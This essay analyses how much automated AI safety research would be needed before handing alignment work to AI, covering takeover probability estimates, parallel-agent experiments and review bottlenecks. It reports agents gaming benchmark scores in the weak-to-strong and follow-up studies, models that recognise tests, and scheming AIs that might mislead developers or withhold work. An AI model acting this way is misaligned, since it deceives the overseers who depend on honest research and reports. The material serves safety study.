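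Greenblatt estimates a 40 percent chance that the AI at handover would be scheming if nobody tried to prevent it, and he counts scheming at that point as immediate defeat. He estimates a 20 percent chance of scheming for the earlier superhuman coder, but considers it survivable at that stage. He thinks well-directed safety work might reduce the 40 percent to about 15, while the work that companies are likely to do might reduce it to 25. An AI that isn't scheming could still have poor judgment on questions that are hard to check, or the company might never seriously attempt a handover. He put the chance of failing in one of these ways at 20 percent with well-directed work and 60 percent otherwise. He later said that 60 percent was too pessimistic but didn't give a new figure.

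| | Well-directed safety work | Safety work as companies would probably do it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is scheming at handover | 15% | 25% |
| Handover fails for another reason | 20% | 60% (later "too pessimistic") |
| Alignment falls behind after handover | 20% | 20% |
| Everything succeeds, if the figures are multiplied | 54% | 24% |

Greenblatt didn't multiply out the whole chain. For the part before handover, he gave a total risk of about 25 percent in the first column and 70 percent in the second. The second total follows from his figures, but the first should be 32 percent unless the two kinds of failure overlap. He thought the real situation was somewhat better than these numbers, because companies that don't aim for a handover would have other plans that might work.

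Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected to the 60 percent. He argued that by the time of handover, capability research would also need good judgment on tasks that are hard to check, so a company would have to solve that problem anyway. He also pointed out that the estimate had already accounted for scheming separately. Greenblatt answered that capability researchers get clearer feedback, while an AI studying scheming in a much stronger AI is studying something that tries to avoid detection. He also worried that a large society of AIs might drift over time in a way that ruined alignment research but left AI research productive. Shah thought the two kinds of research would usually fail together. He added that much alignment work, including most interpretability, doesn't need a real schemer to study.

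If the chance of failed handover were 40 percent instead of 60, the chance that everything succeeds in the second column would rise from 24 to 36 percent. But there are also risks besides scheming and bad judgment. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that agents with no wish to sabotage anything could still produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments.

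Greenblatt's later figures cover a similar range. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), he put the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent in a world with strong political will to prevent it and 75 percent in one where hardly anyone tries. In 2026 he and Thomas Larsen drafted a plan for a responsible company that leads its rivals by one to twelve months, pauses once its AI is capable enough for handover, and spends most of the lead on safety. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* includes their warning that "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover". This is more pessimistic than the 54 percent chance of success in the table, even though the plan allows for a pause and the 2025 estimate does not.

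### After handover

For the second half, Greenblatt proposes a threshold. If more than 100,000 agents at the level of the handover AI each do 20 serial years of work before AIs become three standard deviations better, the agents find an alignment method that works at any level of ability, and the outcome is good. Otherwise, AI takes over. Three standard deviations is more than half the distance from the median to the best person in a field of 2 million. Greenblatt calls this threshold a stupid guess, though somewhat more cautious than his real view.

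At 40 times human speed, 20 serial years take half a calendar year. Greenblatt thought it about 65 percent likely that AIs would gain the three standard deviations faster than that, which would leave only a 35 percent chance of success. But the safety agents improve too. Allowing for limited computing power, he guessed that an AI one standard deviation better is as useful as one that runs 3 times as fast, and an AI two standard deviations better as useful as one that runs 10 times as fast. He concluded that if ability rises steadily, the work gets done if the whole rise takes more than about 0.05 years, or 18 days. He thought a rise that slow was much more likely, and put the chance that things turn out fine at perhaps 80 percent.

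The 18 days are a little optimistic. If the gains arrive in steps, the agents spend a third of the period at each of the three levels, and their average speed is

40 × (1 + 3 + 10) ÷ 3 ≈ 187 times human speed

At that speed, 20 serial years of work take 0.11 calendar years, or 39 days. If the gains arrive smoothly and reach 30 times by the end, the average speed is 40 × (30 − 1) ÷ ln 30 ≈ 341, and the work takes 0.06 years, or 21 days.

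The stepwise version also shows how unevenly the work falls:

| Safety agents | Effective speed | Calendar time | Serial years | Researcher-years from 100,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The handover AI | 40 | 13 days | 1.4 | 140,000 |
| One standard deviation better | 120 | 13 days | 4.3 | 430,000 |
| Two standard deviations better | 400 | 13 days | 14.3 | 1.4 million |

More than 70 percent of the 20 years comes from the strongest agents. But those agents are safe to use only if weaker ones have already aligned them, and the handover AI has only 1.4 serial years to align the next level. The pass mark is based on the total amount of work, so a takeoff could meet it and still go wrong in the first two weeks. Greenblatt acknowledges that what matters is whether alignment keeps up with capabilities at each point.

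On the other hand, Greenblatt may be too pessimistic in assuming that the company would keep 95 percent of its resources on capabilities whatever its AIs advise. He hopes that trustworthy AIs would persuade its leaders to do something else.

### Two million researcher-years or a hundred million

Earlier in the thread, Greenblatt had assumed 1 million AIs, somewhat smarter than humans, each doing the equivalent of 100 years of work. That is 100 million researcher-years, 50 times as much as 100,000 agents doing 20 years each. Habryka noticed the gap and asked whether the estimate could really allow for it. He had doubted the larger figure because, after a quick mental calculation of how much work AIs could do without a slowdown, it seemed very unlikely to him on a wide range of views about AI.

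The ratio of safety labor to capability labor helps to explain why. With a split of 5 to 95, every researcher-year of safety work comes with 19 of capability work. For AIs to do 100 million researcher-years of safety work before the danger point, reaching that point would have to take 1.9 billion researcher-years of capability work. For 2 million, it would have to take 38 million. The three-month takeoff in the growth-law example took 26 million and gave 1.4 million researcher-years of safety work, which is 70 percent of 2 million and about 1 percent of 100 million. But if superintelligence needed software a million times better instead of a thousand times, the same growth law would give around 800 million researcher-years of safety work, well over 100 million.

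Greenblatt answered that he had meant the two figures for different purposes. A million AIs working for a century was his example of a situation so unlike the present that nobody could describe it as using current techniques. The smaller figure was closer to a best guess at how much labor would remove most of the risk. He added that a factor of 5 in years and a factor of 10 in agents were both within his margin of error, and that extra agents working in parallel might add little unless AIs were extremely good at coordinating. Habryka still disagreed with the estimate, but he no longer thought the smaller figure was obviously wrong.

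An older calculation gives nearly the same amount using a different method. In *Some thoughts on automating alignment research*, Finnveden (2023) imagines a cautious group of developers that stops improving its AI when further progress becomes too dangerous, then uses its lead to work on alignment. He assumes that 100 tokens contribute as much to alignment as one second of a human researcher's work. Each month of lead would then provide the work of 15,000 researchers for 15 months, or about 19,000 researcher-years. If the model were trained on 1,000 times as much computing power in a third of the time, each month would provide the work of 1.5 million researchers for 15 months, or about 1.9 million researcher-years.

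By that measure, a single month would nearly meet Greenblatt's pass mark, but it would fall far short in serial years, because each of Finnveden's researchers would do only 1.25 serial years of work in the month and would need 16 months to reach 20. Finnveden says he more or less made up the figure of 100 tokens. He also reports only about a third as many researchers as his inputs imply, because he divides a total that leaves out nights and weekends by a speed that includes them.

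### Steam engines, moon rockets and theorems

Greenblatt doesn't derive the 20-year figure, and no one else has a firm alternative. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says nobody knows how much labor it would take to solve the main technical problems, and treats this as a reason not to bet that a reduced amount would be enough. Greenblatt's later Redwood Research post on handover, *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, acknowledges that it doesn't give a clear picture of exactly what handover requires.

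Many safety researchers discuss the difficulty of alignment using a chart by Chris Olah of Anthropic. It runs from "trivial" through the steam engine, the Apollo program and P versus NP to "impossible". P versus NP is the unsolved question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. In *How hard a problem is alignment*, Dearnaley (2026) had language models estimate how many person-years the items on the chart took, to compare them with AI safety.

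| Effort | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety, about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000 to 30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of the Apollo program | about 3.5 million |
| P versus NP, including work still to come | 6,000 to 60,000 |
| AI safety so far | 3,600 to 27,000 |
| AI safety in total, if it is 10 to 20 percent done | 18,000 to 270,000 |
| Greenblatt's pass mark | 2 million |
| Greenblatt's earlier example | 100 million |

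The 10 to 20 percent figure is Dearnaley's guess, based on how far older fields had come after a similar amount of work. By 1870, after about 3,600 person-years, steam engineers had the safety valve and most of the relevant physics, and AI safety seems to him slightly less advanced than that. Rocketry had received the same amount of work by around 1945, when the V-2 could carry a warhead 200 miles, and AI safety seems to him further along than rocketry was then. He concludes that alignment is probably harder than making steam engines safe and easier than reaching the moon.

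If he is right, between 14,000 and 240,000 person-years of work remain, and Greenblatt's 2 million is at least eight times that. Even an alignment problem as large as Apollo would need less than twice Greenblatt's figure. But the error bars are very wide. The language models' estimates of how much safety work people have done so far differed, and one range from ChatGPT began where the highest comparable range from Claude ended. Person-years also don't measure how long the work took. Steam-engine safety took two centuries and rocketry about seventy years, partly because engineers had to build things and watch them fail. Twenty serial years is short by comparison.

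The difficulty of P versus NP can't be measured in labor. Dearnaley's estimate for it is close to the one for steam-engine safety and far below the one for Apollo. The problem is hard because it seems to need a new idea, and no government could get one by hiring hundreds of thousands of people, as the United States did for Apollo. If alignment is like that, extra researcher-years only allow more attempts at finding the idea. Soares made a related objection in the thread under Raemon's post. He doubts that a lot of unremarkable labor adds up to a solution, or that people could tell when AIs were on the right track.

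*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) gives a reason to distrust estimates based on progress so far. Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, considers current models fairly well aligned. If all that remained were bad behavior that people can easily detect, he would place alignment at the easy end of Olah's chart. But he expects the hard part to begin when people can no longer check what models do and misaligned models hide their misalignment better than those found so far. He thinks the evidence has not ruled out a problem the size of Apollo, in which case Dearnaley's 10 to 20 percent may mostly describe the easy part. Hubinger supports using AI to automate alignment research, but warns that a company in a race might run out of time if it leaves everything to the end.

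The requirement can also be expressed as a ratio. *Understanding how hard alignment is may be the most important research direction right now* divides the number of years it would take to build human-level AI with more than 95 percent confidence in its safety by the number of years it will take on the current path. People who dismiss the alignment problem imply a ratio of about 1. The leading companies seem to imply 1.1 to 1.5, and many researchers at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, give substantial weight to ratios of 2 or much more. On Greenblatt's five-year schedule, a ratio of 1.1 adds six months, 1.5 adds two and a half years, and 2 adds five years.

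Gan states the requirement as a reduction in danger. In his scenario, the final model is about 57 times as dangerous as a proposed risk limit allows, so safety research has to halve the danger 5.8 times. If all computing power goes to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and all 5.8 take at least 17.2 months. At the usual 5 percent share, each halving takes about eight months and the total is nearly four years. Greenblatt's agents need 39 days with the same share. Most of the difference arises because a larger or faster AI workforce doesn't speed up learning in Gan's model, whereas Greenblatt's agents learn in proportion to their speed. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

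People now think a faster pace is necessary, too. *Could we automate AI alignment research* quotes an interview in which Jan Leike, then co-leading OpenAI's Superalignment team, hoped for automated researchers that could do thousands of years of work every week. At 5,000 researcher-years a week, Greenblatt's 2 million would take almost eight years.

### Which inputs matter most

Greenblatt put a 65 percent chance on AIs gaining three standard deviations within half a year, and his 80 percent chance of success implies roughly a 20 percent chance that they do so within 0.05 years (about 18 days). A lognormal distribution through those two points has a median of about three months. It gives a 67 percent chance that the rise takes longer than 39 days, the minimum in the stepwise calculation, so correcting the arithmetic alone lowers his chance of success from 80 to 67 percent.

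The same curve shows the effect of changing one input while holding the others fixed. Each entry gives the shortest time that a rise of three standard deviations could take and still leave enough time for the safety work, and the chance that the real rise takes at least that long.

| Input (value in the estimate) | Less favorable | More favorable |
|---|---|---|
| Serial years needed (20) | 100: 196 days, 34% | 4: 8 days, 90% |
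| Worth of better agents (3 and 10 times) | no gain: 183 days, 35% | smooth rise to 30 times: 21 days, 78% |
| Standard deviations before takeover (3) | 2: 137 days, 41% | 4: 12 days, 85% |
| Safety share (5 percent) | 1 percent: 114 days, 45% | one third: 11 days, 87% |
| Starting speed (40 times human) | 20: 78 days, 53% | 50: 31 days, 71% |

The entries for takeover at two or four standard deviations assume the same pace of improvement per standard deviation. The entries for the safety share keep the number of agents at 100,000 and use Steinhardt's rule to calculate how much faster or slower they run with a larger or smaller share of chips. They leave out the effect on capability research.

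Doubling or halving the serial years needed, the starting speed or the length of the rise changes the chance of success by 12 to 14 percentage points. The labor needed affects the answer most because it is the most uncertain of these inputs. Greenblatt allows a factor of 5 in the years needed, and the other estimates of labor differ by much more, whereas published guesses at the starting speed run from about 20 to 50 times human speed. Adding agents at the same speed changes nothing in the table, because Greenblatt's pass mark counts serial years once there are 100,000 agents.

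The estimate also depends heavily on the point at which takeover becomes possible. Moving that point from three standard deviations to two cuts the time by only a third, but it excludes the agents that would have done most of the research.

Greenblatt now seems to expect a slightly slower takeoff. In an August 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, he gave a median of four or five years of AI progress in the year after AI automates AI research. By Redwood Research's conversion, three standard deviations correspond to about two and a half years of recent progress, which would take six to seven and a half months at that pace. That is at least twice the three-month median implied by the 2025 figures, and would raise the 67 percent to around 80. The comparison is loose because the two periods start at different points. He also told Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that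 basic methods for supervising stronger AIs had worked better than he expected, which is mild evidence for a smaller requirement.

### When slow takeoff and hard alignment go together

The table changes one input at a time, but two of the most important ones may be connected. Lifland argued in the thread that if capability research runs into diminishing returns, alignment research probably does too. If small experiments and theory reveal little about how large models behave, capability researchers would need far more labor to reach superintelligence, which would slow the takeoff, but alignment researchers would also need more labor. If small experiments are informative, both kinds of research get easier. If the inputs are connected in this way, the speed of takeoff affects the chance of solving alignment in time less than the table implies.

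Lifland concluded that Greenblatt should hold a more extreme probability, in whichever direction he already leaned. This puzzled Greenblatt at first, but the distribution above shows why. Suppose the labor needed is as uncertain as the length of the rise, with a median of 20 serial years and an 80 percent interval from about 2 to 220. If the two are independent, the chance of success is 62 percent. With a correlation of 0.8 on a logarithmic scale, it is 75 percent, because long requirements now mostly coincide with long takeoffs and the typical case, in which the work gets done in time, becomes more common. With a median requirement of 100 serial years, the work doesn't get done in time in the typical case, and the same correlation lowers the chance of success from 38 to 25 percent.

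Greenblatt mostly agreed that the correlation exists, but described a case in which the opposite would hold. Intelligence might have a small, simple core that someone could discover largely from first principles. A developer that found it could reach superintelligence very quickly, with little relevant experience of weaker systems, and that inexperience would make alignment harder. Safety labor falls furthest short when a fast takeoff coincides with a hard alignment problem, and the more likely that combination is, the less anyone can count on the two difficulties offsetting each other.

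## How much research progress the labor would produce

The 2 million researcher-years in Greenblatt's estimate equal 2,000 years of work by a field of 1,000 people. They would produce less than 2,000 years of progress, because a field with a hundred times as many researchers makes discoveries less than a hundred times as fast. Many researchers try the same ideas, and some can't start until others finish.

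### The discount for working in parallel

In the growth law for capability research, the exponent λ measures this effect. The same idea gives a rough formula for safety research:

years of progress = (AI agents ÷ human researchers)^λ × speed multiplier × calendar years

If λ is 0.5, progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers. The 100,000 agents outnumber a field of 1,000 by a hundred to one, so at human speed they would advance it 10 times as fast. At 40 times human speed for six months, they would bring 10 × 40 × 0.5 = 200 years of progress. (A field of 600, the 2025 count of technical researchers, would give about 260.) Other exponents give very different results:

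| λ | Gain from 100 times as many researchers | Years of progress in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 times | 50 |
| 0.4 | 6.3 times | 126 |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 200 |
| 0.7 | 25 times | 500 |
| 1 | 100 times | 2,000 |

The formula counts speed in full, on the grounds that a researcher who works faster doesn't interfere with anyone else's work. If the developer instead ran 400,000 agents at 10 times human speed, the agents would still do 2 million researcher-years of work, but with a λ of 0.5 they would produce only 100 years of progress.

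Nobody knows λ well. Economists estimate the returns to research by comparing how fast a field's workforce grows with how fast the field progresses, and for AI they lack good data on both. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes an estimate for language models that used the number of published papers as a stand-in for the number of researchers. The averages from Chan and colleagues even put λ above 1.

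The right exponent may also depend on how many researchers there already are. An exponent of 0.4 makes 1,000 researchers equal to 100 who work 2.5 times as fast, which sounds reasonable, but it also makes them equal to a single researcher who works 16 times as fast, which does not. An exponent that works for a modest expansion can therefore be badly wrong for a large one, such as the hundredfold increase in headcount in the example.

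Trammell (2026) objects to any constant exponent in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, because a constant exponent implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, since they would have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over. On this view, a field's tools for dividing and combining work limit how many researchers it can use at once. If safety research could use only 10,000 of the 100,000 agents, the rest would add nothing, and the 200 years would fall to about 63.

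Trammell expects automation to raise the limit sharply at first. New copies of an AI can start with everything the others have learned and share code and experimental records without years of training. But copies of one model tend to think alike, and Trammell suspects that an Einstein and a Bohr might have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins.

### Evidence from teams of agents

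Researchers have begun to test how well AI agents work in parallel, though with far fewer agents than the estimates assume. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes a system in which up to eight agents build on each other's entries in machine-learning competitions. After 24 hours, one agent ranked, on average, at the 57th percentile of human entrants. Four agents reached the 71st percentile and eight the 72nd, so doubling the number from four to eight added almost nothing. Eight agents that did not share their work leveled off at about the same score as one agent, but sooner.

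*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) reports a similar pattern with larger numbers. Twenty agents working separately achieved 60 to 94 percent of the gain that about 100 achieved. Teams kept improving for longer, and between 10 and 20 agents, each extra agent raised the score twice as much in teams as it did working alone. Agents also duplicate work when no coordinator assigns tasks. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), they repeatedly built the same feature.

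These results suggest a heavy discount, but one comparison in *AIRA_2* suggests a smaller one. Eight agents working for three hours scored slightly higher than one agent working for 24 hours with the same total chip time. If λ were 0.5, eight agents would do the work of only 2.8, and the single agent should have scored clearly higher.

The single agent may have lost because today's agents use long periods badly. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, found that agents make smaller and smaller changes as their record of past attempts grows. On one task, two thirds of a single agent's spending went on turns that produced nothing to test. When the researchers deleted a stalled agent's record and restarted it from its best solution, its score rose by 4.5 percent, compared with 1.6 percent when it carried on. The restart also cost about half as much. Teams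 of four agents with periodic restarts beat four separate agents on all four tasks, by 10 percent on average.

If that weakness persists, an agent that does 20 serial years of thinking may produce much less than 20 years' worth of results. But the same experiments suggest that part of the shortfall comes from poor organization, which developers can improve with little effort. None of the experiments measures λ. A competition score can't be converted into years of a field's progress, and a result for 100 agents is weak evidence about 100,000. Trammell proposes giving progressively larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work.

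### Waiting for experiments

The 200-year estimate also depends on agents doing every part of a project 40 times as fast. Suppose human researchers spend a quarter of a project waiting for experiments, and AI can't shorten the wait. Agents that do everything else 40 times as fast would finish the project only 3.7 times as fast, producing 19 years of progress instead of 200. If waiting took a tenth of the project, they would produce 41 years of progress, and if it took half, 10 years.

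*Athanor* (2026) describes a four-day automated project on post-training, the stage in which developers shape a finished model's behavior. The AI agents spent 87 percent of their time waiting for computing jobs and 3.6 percent reasoning. Doing everything else 40 times as fast would have saved less than 13 percent of the time. Running the agents cost about $1,100, while the chips for their experiments cost $10,800.

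Agents with better research taste would need fewer experiments, so they would spend less time waiting for results. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts, estimates that taste improves with general ability about 1.7 times as fast as it does under Kokotajlo's settings for the AI Futures Model.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 and final training runs took the other 10 percent. They found no data on how much of any developer's research budget goes to running AI researchers. So 200 years is a better guess for theory than for work that depends on training large models, where the figure could easily be ten times lower.

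### Reading ten million tokens a second

A result only counts as progress once people, or AI systems they have good reason to trust, know that it is right. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) estimates how much material human supervisors would face. If 10,000 agents each write 1,000 tokens a second, they produce 10 million tokens a second, or nearly a trillion a day. A thousand researchers reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week average about 86 million words a day. If a token is roughly a word, the agents write about 10,000 times as much as the researchers can read. Lermen expects this ratio to reach a million by 2030 if the number of agents grows with the world's computing power.

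The rate of 1,000 tokens a second comes from a demonstration on fast chips and is probably too high for most research agents. More importantly, supervisors don't have to read everything the agents write. Scientists rarely see all of their colleagues' thinking, and they judge most work by the resulting paper.

Suppose the agents write one 10,000-word paper for each researcher-year of work. The 2 million papers would contain 20 billion words, and 1,000 people could read about 16 billion of them, or 80 percent, in six months. But checking a paper takes much longer than reading it. If a proper check takes one person a week, those 1,000 people could check 26,000 papers in the same period, or 1.3 percent of the total. Human checking could then limit progress more than a shortage of agents would.

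AI could do most of the reviewing. Cheap AI monitors could read everything and pass doubtful cases to stronger ones, and people would see only summaries and the hardest questions. Lermen doubts that this solves the problem, because the developer would need a trustworthy AI reviewer, and producing one is itself a goal of alignment research. Models' written reasoning doesn't always reflect how they reached an answer, and future models may not reason in words at all. People also tend to stop checking an automated process once it has worked well for a while.

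A small version of the arrangement has worked. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods against ten kinds of misbehavior. Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another checked that the paper described the code accurately. AI reviewers then read the full record of the work. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, none of which produced a method that the researchers reported. In two thirds of the 39, the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a lucky score.

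Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Their reviewers also had clear rules to enforce and a separate automated test of whether each method worked. An AI reviewer of a new theory of alignment would have neither, and it might share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the theory.

### Nine agents on one alignment problem

The best-known test of automated alignment research used nine agents. (Lermen's paper mistakenly mentions thousands.) In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 a problem that resembles people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A small, weak model labels training examples, with many mistakes, and a stronger model has to learn from them. A score of 0 means that the stronger model does no better than the weak model, and a score of 1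 means that it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

Two of the researchers spent seven days adapting four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, the agents put in about seven times as many hours, so the result doesn't show that the agents were more productive per hour than the researchers.

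The agents did much better when each began with a different, loosely worded direction, such as using interpretability tools. Without these directions, they soon settled on similar ideas, though they still scored almost three times as high as the researchers. The exponent λ is meant to capture this duplication of ideas, which appeared with only nine agents.

The methods carried over only partly to other settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics problems and 0.47 on coding problems, twice the score of the best human-designed method on coding. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on coding. Wen and colleagues also tried just one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model. It improved performance by half a point, too little to distinguish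 from chance. They suspect that they adapted the idea poorly.

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the weak teacher. Others worked out the correct labels for individual test questions by changing one answer at a time and checking how the score changed. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught, but finding them took human attention, and a larger team of agents would have required more of it.

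The follow-up by Chen and colleagues, published in August, gives better evidence that results can carry over. Five agents at a time worked on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). For every problem, the best method also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the original. When the agents trained against only one test, the improvement didn't generalize.

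Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favors the agents because they could test and revise about 150 methods per problem, while the researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it performed. The agents did no better or worse when they started from the human ideas.

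In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving the behavior of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It raised the model's score on simulated conversations to 65 percent, close to the 72 percent that Anthropic's full alignment training achieved. Agents would have to do this kind of work during a takeoff, when each generation aligns the next. But the Opus model was only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, and the score covered only failures the researchers already knew how to test for.

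Short experiments made this possible. Each training run took under two hours in the original study and about half an hour in the follow-up. In six months, an agent could run 8,760 half-hour experiments one after another, but only about 60 three-day experiments. Chen and colleagues expect the harder problems to need longer experiments, because some misbehavior may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days.

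### Ten thousand agents and a theorem

Agents have made their most striking progress on a problem whose solutions can be checked much more strictly. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents settled one of the most famous questions in mathematics by proving that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in a finite time, even when the fluid starts at rest and the force on it is smooth. The proof came 88 hours after the first agents started, and OpenAI moved many of the agents over from other problems partway through, so the work took at most 880,000 agent-hours. If each agent-hour counts as an hour of human work, that is at most 440 researcher-years, less than a four-thousandth of the 2 million in Greenblatt's estimate.

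The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on the problem, or roughly 40 a second each, a small fraction of the rate Lermen assumes. A thousand people reading full time would still need about four years to get through them. Nobody had to read them all to check the proof, because an AI system spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

OpenAI could therefore ignore nearly everything the agents had written, including failed attempts and nonsense, as long as one proof passed. Under those conditions, extra agents add chances of success without adding much work for reviewers. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports an estimate by OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck that the computing cost several million dollars. Willison, a software developer and blogger, calculates that the tokens for all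 the problems OpenAI tried would have cost $15 million at public prices, including about $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes.

People still contributed a lot. Quanta Magazine traces the approach to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had already produced infinite speeds in related equations using forces that weren't smooth. OpenAI's staff collected the most useful ideas from each group of agents and passed them to the others. People also have to confirm that the statement a computer has checked is the one mathematicians care about. This was fairly easy for Navier–Stokes because the Clay Mathematics Institute had published an exact statement of the problem in 2000.

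### Safety problems with and without a check

No institute has published an exact statement of the alignment problem. A computer can check a theorem about an idealized AI, but not whether the theorem's definition of "deceptive" covers what a real model might do. Some safety problems come with a useful test all the same:

| Safety problem | Available check | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
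| Proving a theorem about idealized AI systems | Proof checker | Real systems may not fit the definitions |
| Training a strong model with a weak supervisor | Score against known answers | The method may fail where nobody knows the answer |
| Reducing jailbreaks, sycophancy and similar faults | Benchmarks and simulated conversations | The model may behave differently outside the tests |
| Preventing faults that appear after days of work | Long trials | Rare faults may not appear in time |
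| Detecting scheming in a model that recognizes tests | No reliable one | The model may behave well only when tested |
| Deciding when an AI should accept correction | Human judgment | People may agree on a bad answer |

Agents can already make rapid progress on the second and third problems. They could probably do the same on the first, given how well they do at mathematics. Solutions to the fourth can be checked, but checking them takes calendar time.

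The fifth may be the most dangerous, because a better score could mean only that a model has become better at recognizing tests. Lermen cites an Anthropic report on Claude Mythos Preview in which the model said in about 1 percent of transcripts that it was being tested, while its internal workings showed signs of such awareness in 29 percent. An automated researcher that trained a model only to stop saying it was being tested could make the problem worse while the score improved.

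Capability researchers get clearer feedback than alignment researchers, as Greenblatt told Shah. Lermen therefore expects automation to speed up capability research much more than alignment research. If so, safety research that gets 5 percent of the labor would produce less than 5 percent of the progress.

Anthropic hopes that agents can help close this gap. If they find methods that let a weak supervisor train a strong model across many fields, developers could use those methods to train AI to judge research that has no simple score. Wen and colleagues chose their problem partly for this reason. They expect alignment research to be limited less by a shortage of people who can propose and test ideas, and more by a shortage of good evaluations for agents to work against. The first result on coding problems, 0.47, suggests that such methods don't yet work reliably even where the right answers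 are known.

The untestable problems matter more if they make up more of the work. Suppose alignment needs 50 years of progress at the human field's pace on problems whose solutions can be checked well, and five years on problems that only people can judge. If the agents made 200 years of progress every six months, they would finish the first part in less than seven weeks, but the second would still take five years, however many agents the developer ran.

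## Whether the labor can be trusted

Suppose 100,000 AI agents study a developer's next model for six months and conclude that it is safe. Their conclusion could be false for three reasons. The agents could be scheming, in which case they might withhold their best work or mislead the developer. They could have gamed the measure of success, for instance by adjusting the model until it passed the safety tests without becoming any safer. Or they could be sincere but wrong about a question whose answer nobody knows how to check.

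Each failure needs a different remedy. Harder tests leave less room for gaming, but they don't help with a question that has no test, and a scheming AI may behave well on any test it recognizes. An agent that occasionally games a test isn't necessarily scheming, so a developer could establish that none of its agents is scheming and still get worthless research, as Bowkis and colleagues warn.

### What would have to go right

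In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out what a developer would need to rely on this labor. His goal is an AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. A developer could reach this goal without a handover, because people could still supervise the work.

Carlsmith names three conditions. People must be able to evaluate the research, including ideas that no experiment or proof can settle. They must prevent AIs from scheming, or get safe, expert-level work from AIs that scheme. They must also commit enough time, data, computing power and staff. He thinks people have a real chance of meeting all three, but finds failure on any of them worryingly plausible.

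People can evaluate research by examining the work itself or the process that produced it. A police investigator who hears a detailed alibi does both, checking whether the story is consistent and considering whether the suspect could have invented it. An ordinary suspect probably couldn't have, but a superintelligent one could, so the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, the value of a convincing paper by an AI depends on what the AI was trying to do.

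A developer can study whether an AI's safety research can be trusted by testing how the AI generalizes. The developer trains the AI on easy problems, checks its work on somewhat harder ones, and uses the results to predict how it will behave on problems too hard for anyone to check. This prediction is unreliable if the AI is scheming, because the AI may behave well only while people can check its work.

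Carlsmith expects the difficulty to vary with the kind of research. Some alignment research aims to improve a number, such as how often a model flatters its users. Much of the rest resembles ordinary science, in which ideas have to fit experimental results, and people have a good record of judging such work. He worries most about "conceptual" research, where people can only think and argue, as in philosophy or long-range forecasting. Overall strategies for aligning a superintelligence mostly fall into this category, unlike relativity, whose predictions physicists could test.

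Carlsmith therefore wants to begin with research that people can check. Once AIs do experimental alignment research well, a developer could have them run vast numbers of experiments on evaluation methods. For example, it could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialties can use the AI to reproduce them. It could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether people find more of them with AI help. Methods that worked could then help people judge conceptual research.

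This plan assumes that people can build the first trustworthy AI researcher without a major conceptual advance, and Carlsmith is only cautiously optimistic about that. If that advance is necessary and people can't make it on their own, they would need help from a trustworthy AI before they had built one.

Commercial incentives may help, since companies also want AI to do good work in other fields that are hard to evaluate, such as biology and business strategy, and will spend heavily on the problem. But the solutions may come too late in the takeoff, and a flawed safety assessment may lead to irreversible harm, whereas a company can repeat a failed training run. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suspects that clearer feedback makes capability research inherently easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on automating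 alignment.

### A hundred thousand copies of one opinion

The formula for total safety labor multiplies researcher-years by the usable fraction, so if 80 percent of the research is sound, 2 million researcher-years yield 1.6 million. This works when errors are scattered at random among the agents, but copies of one model tend to fail together because they have the same training and the same weights (the numbers that determine the model's behavior).

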